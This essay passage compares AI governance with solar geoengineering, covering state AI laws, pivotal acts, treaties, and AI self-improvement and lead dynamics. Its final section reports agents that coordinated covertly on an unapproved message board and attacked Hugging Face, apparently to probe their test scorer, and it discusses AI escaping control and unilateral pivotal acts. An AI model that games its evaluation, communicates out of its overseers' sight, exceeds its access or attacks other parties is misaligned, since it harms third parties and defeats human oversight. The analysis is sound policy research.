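In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) chose AI, gene editing and carbon dioxide removal as technologies that might hold lessons for governing solar geoengineering. They argue that governance works better when the authority behind it is legitimate, monitoring makes unilateral action visible, and the public is involved early enough to influence a technology's direction. American state laws on AI have made progress on visibility, but they hardly address who has legitimate authority.

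California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

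These laws give regulators and the public information they would otherwise lack, but they don't give anyone the power to approve an act that would change the world. A developer planning to disable its rivals would break ordinary laws against hacking and destroying property, and no state official could give it permission. A report within 72 hours would be useful after a near miss, but a pivotal act might be over before the report was due. The fine for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

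On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits instead asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

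A court offers a fair procedure, with public arguments and a right of appeal. But a halt would affect AI users around the world, most of whom have no connection with a Californian court. The halt would also apply to only five companies, so Chinese developers could continue. Even a court willing to stop those companies could not authorise one of them to stop everyone else.

### Whether AI should decide

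Later that month, some leaders of these companies argued over how much authority AI itself should have. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

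Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction makes sense for cars but is much harder to apply to a pivotal act. With a car, people choose the destination, the law sets the rules of the road, and the car does the driving. An AI told to "stop anyone from building dangerous AI" would have to decide which projects were dangerous, how much force to use and what to do about a government that resisted. In most countries, legislatures, courts and police make those decisions. A developer could make its AI ask for human approval before each step, but the people approving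 would be the developer's own staff, whom nobody elected.

All three men also run competing AI businesses, so each has a reason to sound more trustworthy than the others. More importantly, a company can keep humans in charge of its AI without giving anyone outside it a say.

### Who should hold the power to shut AI down

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't think AI developers should be the ones planning to build them. One example is an electromagnetic pulse device that people could use quickly and widely without explosives or nuclear weapons. People might need such devices if an AI escaped onto the internet, or if an irresponsible country was building AI unsafely. A pulse device has no aims of its own, so it can't deceive its owners as an AI that prescribed or carried out the attack could.

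Many countries treat dangerous industries in a similar way. A chemical company has its own safety staff, but the power to close a rival's plant belongs to a public regulator. The regulator gains nothing from closing the plant, and the owner can challenge the decision in court.

Getting permission could also make the act itself safer. One participant in the 2022 debate described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which an actor with broad political support can manage with much weaker technology than one acting alone would need. If police and inspectors in most countries were willing to close illegal data centres, nobody would need an AI capable of finding and melting every GPU on Earth. A weaker system would be easier to test and to align.

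Yudkowsky's question about who would run the pulse devices applies here too. Some government or international body would have to keep them and decide when to use them. A device that can disable a dangerous data centre can also disable a competitor's or a hospital's. If each country had its own devices, a false alarm could start a war. If one international body had them all, its strongest members might control it, or a veto might stop it from acting in a real emergency. The body might also need advice from the company that built an AI to tell that the AI had escaped.

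These are serious problems, but people have dealt with versions of them before. A government can require several officials to agree before anyone uses a weapon, publish the conditions for its use, and punish anyone who violates them. Critch's proposal would at least give the power to people with some public authority, though he leaves most of the institutional design to others.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

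MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed that governments negotiate a halt before anyone needs emergency powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by members of its technical governance team, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Countries in the coalition would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would verify this by tracking AI chips and checking their use. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using safe existing AI.

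The agreement would aim for much of what a pivotal act is supposed to achieve by stopping every developer from building the most dangerous systems. Its procedure would be far better, because governments would negotiate the terms openly and accept the same limits themselves. MIRI concedes that the political will doesn't yet exist and that advances in AI could make the limits less effective.

It does less well on consent. Two governments would have most of the influence, and China's citizens can't vote theirs out. Other countries could join, but largely on terms that suited the two leaders. If a country stayed outside and built a large training cluster, members would have to either force it to stop or tolerate the cluster, which could defeat the coalition's purpose. A large coalition has a better claim to use force than a single company does, but the country being forced to stop would still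 not have consented.

People who expect great benefits from advanced AI have another objection. If AI could cure major diseases, a halt lasting decades would mean that many people died who could have been saved, and they would have had as little say in the decision as anybody else. MIRI would answer that nobody benefits from a technology that kills everyone. This is persuasive to people who share MIRI's estimate of the danger, but a treaty would also need support from governments that don't.

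Both MIRI's proposed halt and the 2010 decision on geoengineering are meant to last until the risks are acceptable, and someone would have to judge when they are. If the United States and China had to agree to end the halt, either could prolong it to hold the other back. If either could leave at will, the halt would last only until one of them thought it could win the race.

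## Where AI differs: general use, commercial demand and self-improvement

Countries would give up much more by halting advanced AI development than they have by holding off on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). When governments reaffirmed the 2010 decision on geoengineering, they were agreeing not to use something nobody had built. Halting AI development would mean giving up better versions of products that hospitals, companies and armies already use.

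### One use against many

SAI's only purpose is to cool the planet. A country that banned it would lose a quick way to do that, which could be a serious loss if warming got much worse, but it would lose little else. Its atmospheric scientists could continue most of their work, and no other use for heavy stratospheric aircraft has been valuable enough for anyone to build them.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI to nuclear technology because failures could be catastrophic and irreversible, and to the steam engine and electricity because it is useful almost everywhere. This combination makes AI hard to restrict. A model that can help a chemist design a drug may also help somebody design a pathogen, and because both abilities are in the same model, a government has no separate product to ban.

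AI research is also hard to confine to one purpose. Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers invented it to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first tried reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many other fields.

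An AI that could carry out a pivotal act by finding and stopping every dangerous project would need much the same skills in hacking, planning and engineering as one that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the milder claim that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI agents. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it hopes to build such a researcher by March 2028. But Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop companies from building one, also thinks that only a dangerous system could carry out a pivotal act. SAI differs because spraying sulfur adds almost nothing to the greenhouse gases that make people want to spray it.

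The lesson that a ban on research can prevent use applies less well to AI. The Non-Use Agreement would end activities that people can recognise and do without, such as outdoor experiments. A ban on everything that makes AI more capable would also stop people from improving medical software.

### Whether a narrower ban would work

A limit on the largest training runs would avoid much of this loss. People could keep using existing models and developers could keep training small ones, so a hospital would lose only the improvements that a larger model would have brought. But better algorithms would gradually let developers train more capable models within the limit.

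Paul Christiano's proposal would deal with that problem directly. He wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready for more capable systems, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Algorithms are harder to inspect than data centres, but automated research is expensive. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that over the summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day each to more than $7,000. At that rate, a hundred researchers would use about $255 million worth in a year. An inspector inside the company could look for spending like that, although it would be harder to spot at a company with more efficient agents.

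Governments could also restrict particular uses of AI, as they do with cars and chemicals. This would help against ordinary misuse, because most companies obey the law and the police can catch some of those that don't. It would do much less to prevent a pivotal act, because a developer willing to break laws against hacking wouldn't be deterred by another law and would still have the model.

So governments can limit training without restricting most everyday uses of AI, though the separation is less complete than with a ban on SAI. People would also give up more over time, as the gap grew between the models they had and the ones they could have had.

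AI's usefulness could make a treaty easier in one respect, because countries that accepted limits could share the benefits of safe systems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises its members access to civil nuclear technology. A treaty against SAI offers no such benefit, and a government that gave up SAI would want help coping with the heat instead.

### Who pays for AI and who would pay for cooling

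Anthropic's revenue shows strong commercial demand for AI. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million, but its revenue covered nearly all of its operating costs, including computing.

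Investment is even larger. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of that went on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Still, the four companies spend as much in an hour as Stardust, the best-funded SAI company, has raised in total.

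SAI would be hard to sell to anyone but governments, however well it worked. If a company cooled the planet for a farmer who paid, the neighbours would get the same cooling for free, so each would have a reason to let somebody else pay. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to voluntary buyers, but few people will pay for a benefit that mostly goes to strangers. An AI company, by contrast, can refuse service to people who don't pay.

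The timing of the income matters more than its size. An AI developer earns money from each model and can use it to build the next, so its customers may end up paying for a system capable of a pivotal act that nobody asked for. An SAI company would earn very little until a government decided to buy. Opponents of SAI therefore had an easier task than opponents of AI would have. SCoPEx, Harvard's proposed experiment with tiny quantities of particles, had no customers relying on it. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that Harvard gave it up in 2024 after years of controversy.

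Contracts make it harder for an AI company to stop. One of Anthropic's equipment leases alone commits it to about $125 billion in rent over five years, an average of $25 billion a year. If its revenue stayed at the rate of the first half of 2026, it would be $32.6 billion a year. Usage-based sales bring in 80 per cent of that revenue, and many customers have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic can delay training its next model and keep selling the current one, as it is doing now. But if competitors released much better models during a long delay, customers could leave while Anthropic still owed the rent.

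Commercial pressure can also encourage caution. Anthropic warned investors that a severe enough AI incident could cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Investors and large customers therefore have reason to ask how the company is managing that risk, and they have more influence over the company than campaigners do. But this pressure works best for accidents that the company would survive or be sued over. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and the threat of bankruptcy probably wouldn't stop a developer who believed that only a pivotal act could prevent such a catastrophe.

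### Stardust and the search for an advantage

SAI is becoming more commercial. Stardust, whose investors include Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, wants to sell to governments. It has hired the lobbying firm Holland & Knight as it seeks regulation and possible US government contracts. The company says it is doing research and development, not deployment, but its investors can make a large return only if some government eventually pays for the technology.

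The field is also becoming more open. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the participants as deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on research into whether climate cooling could ever be feasible, safe and governable. That is a small sum by the standards of AI, but the research could help settle questions that have so far discouraged governments.

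The strategic interest in geoengineering that Lazard's collection describes is the clearest challenge to this contrast with AI. Governments might buy SAI for the same reason they buy weapons, and its lack of private customers would then matter little, since arms makers do very well with governments as their main customers. But the collection covers carbon removal as well as SAI, and its contributors infer what governments and industries want from public information. They also present national strategies as still unformed, so the collection is better evidence of growing interest than of any plan to deploy.

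A full SAI programme would also create a substantial industry. Horton and colleagues estimate that it would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, so its suppliers could together earn about as much as Anthropic does now, and they would lobby to keep the flights going. The commercial difference between SAI and AI is therefore largest today, before any government has started spraying.

### What the doubling time measures

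To double the cooling from SAI, a country would have to deliver roughly twice as much sulfur each year, and the sulfur already delivered would not make further deliveries easier. AI, by contrast, increasingly helps developers build its successors.

The speed of AI progress is usually measured by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR, 2026) found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks whose answers are easy to check.

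At that pace there are 12 / 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings in a year, and

2^3.3 ≈ 10

so the horizon grows roughly tenfold. If the trend continued for another year, models would complete half of the tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

This doesn't mean that AI becomes ten times as intelligent or that developers progress ten times as fast. A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for many jobs, including a pivotal act.

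The tasks are mostly the kind that models are good at. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

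Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the measure made some of the early progress look more impressive than it was. The relationship between task length and difficulty is more regular above 30 minutes, so this objection applies less to recent progress.

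*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A 27-hour estimate that far off could mean a true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Even an error that large equals only a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

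The difference between test problems and real work matters more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison may understate what AI can do, because some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers delegated were impossible, no AI could reach 80 per cent.

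Real-world results look better at a lower success rate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's test figure of 27 hours is about nine times as long. If that gap stayed constant, real work would trail the tests by less than a year, which would only delay AI's effects. But Naam finds that the gap at 80 per cent success grew between June and October. If it keeps growing, the 3.6-month doubling time is a poor guide to what AI will do inside a laboratory.

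### How a lead could become decisive

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research and development. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion.

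*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into stages. More capable models do more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks METR's findings considerably strengthen the case for the first stage. The doubled pace also shows that a shortage of computing power hasn't yet cancelled out the extra work, though it might later, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

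In a simple model of AI self-improvement, the long-run effect depends on whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one. Suppose AI-assisted research brings a gain of 10 per cent. If each gain leads to another 80 per cent as large, the next two are 8 and 6.4 per cent, and all the gains add up to no more than 50 per cent. If each is instead 120 per cent as large as the last, the next two are 12 and 14.4 per cent, and the gains keep growing until some necessary resource runs out. Many people call this second case an intelligence explosion.

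An intelligence explosion could make a small lead decisive even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead, Parekh's figure for the American lead over China. Suppose also that once a developer has automated its research, it progresses at twice the old speed for six months, four times for the next six and eight times for the six after that. The follower does the same nine months later. The table measures progress in months at the old speed, counting from the point where research becomes automated.

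| Months since the leader automated research | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | −3 | 15 |
| 12 | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| 18 | 84 | 24 | 60 |

After a year and a half, the follower is still nine months behind on the calendar, but that lag now equals five years of ordinary progress. The leader might be able to break into the follower's computers in ways that the follower couldn't yet understand. These speeds are invented, and if the speed of progress doubled only once, the gap would stop growing at 18 months of ordinary progress. A follower could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model, while one with fewer chips might fall further behind.

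A lead in SAI would not grow. In Horton and colleagues' scenario, the planet cools by about 0.5°C a decade, so a country that started nine months before a rival with an identical programme would stay less than 0.04°C ahead. Their count of capable states is also based on factories and defence budgets, which change slowly, whereas a similar count for AI could go out of date within months. AI rivals would therefore have less time to negotiate, or to carry out the sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on.

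### The case for a slower path

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will be strong enough to produce an explosion soon. In a conversation published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. An explosion would require AI to keep making better use of a fixed supply of chips and data through many rounds of improvement, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it will. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the same chance above 50 per cent.

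This year, Patel went from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade or more to expecting it by 2030. The main reason was AI's sudden success in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research is even better suited than mathematics to the persistent trial and error that worked there, because a laboratory can use a method that improves its models without having a beautiful theory to explain it.

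Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that deciding what to measure is most of the work, since a model can learn to do well on a bad measure without becoming more useful. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. That is true, but METR's results support Wu on the harder problem of deciding what to measure, because models that couldn't design one useful evaluation would still need people to tell them what counts as progress.

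OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Makrehchi suggests that clear evidence of AI systems improving their own training without human oversight would mark a break with earlier technologies. By that standard the break hasn't happened yet, although AI is doing more of the research each month.

If Erdil is right, AI would be more like SAI in the respect that matters most here, because governments would have years to watch one another's projects, bargain and correct mistakes. A lead of a few months would probably not let anyone stop every rival. But Erdil's lower figure is still a one-in-ten chance within three years, and Davidson expects automation to make progress two or three times faster even without an explosion. At that pace, the same nine-month lead would equal 18 to 27 months of progress at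 today's speed, which might not be decisive but would frighten the follower.

### An AI system that acts against its operator

Although sulfate particles can have effects that nobody predicted, they don't look for ways around the people who released them, as AI agents sometimes do. The best-documented example is the July attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved.

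noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the main figures. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the program that scored their test worked. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to investigate the motives behind the worst ones.

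"Motive" may be too strong a word, because nothing in these findings suggests that the agents wanted power, and their behaviour probably came from training that rewarded high scores. But nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face, whereas almost everything written about unilateral SAI assumes that if the planet starts cooling, some government or company chose to cool it.

The rest of the analogy makes the same assumption. Sanctions might persuade a government to ground its aircraft, but they can't persuade it to stop an AI system it no longer controls. Rivals could still sabotage the data centre, as they would under MAIM, if the system hadn't already copied itself elsewhere. Bostrom and colleagues' formula also becomes harder to apply, because hundreds of agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake at once. An AI system could therefore carry out a unilateral pivotal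 act even if its developer had firmly decided against one.

A pilot or an air force officer in an SAI programme could also ignore orders, but one pilot can't do much to the climate, and running a fleet against its government's wishes would take a large conspiracy. A few people can start hundreds of AI agents, and the agents can coordinate faster than their supervisors can read the messages.

An AI system's ability to act on its own could also protect people from its developer, whereas the particles used in solar geoengineering would cool the planet for anyone who released them. A model that had learned to respect the law might refuse to help its developer attack other companies, as soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders. The developer could try to train the refusal out of the model, but that would take time and involve other staff, one of whom might warn somebody outside the company.
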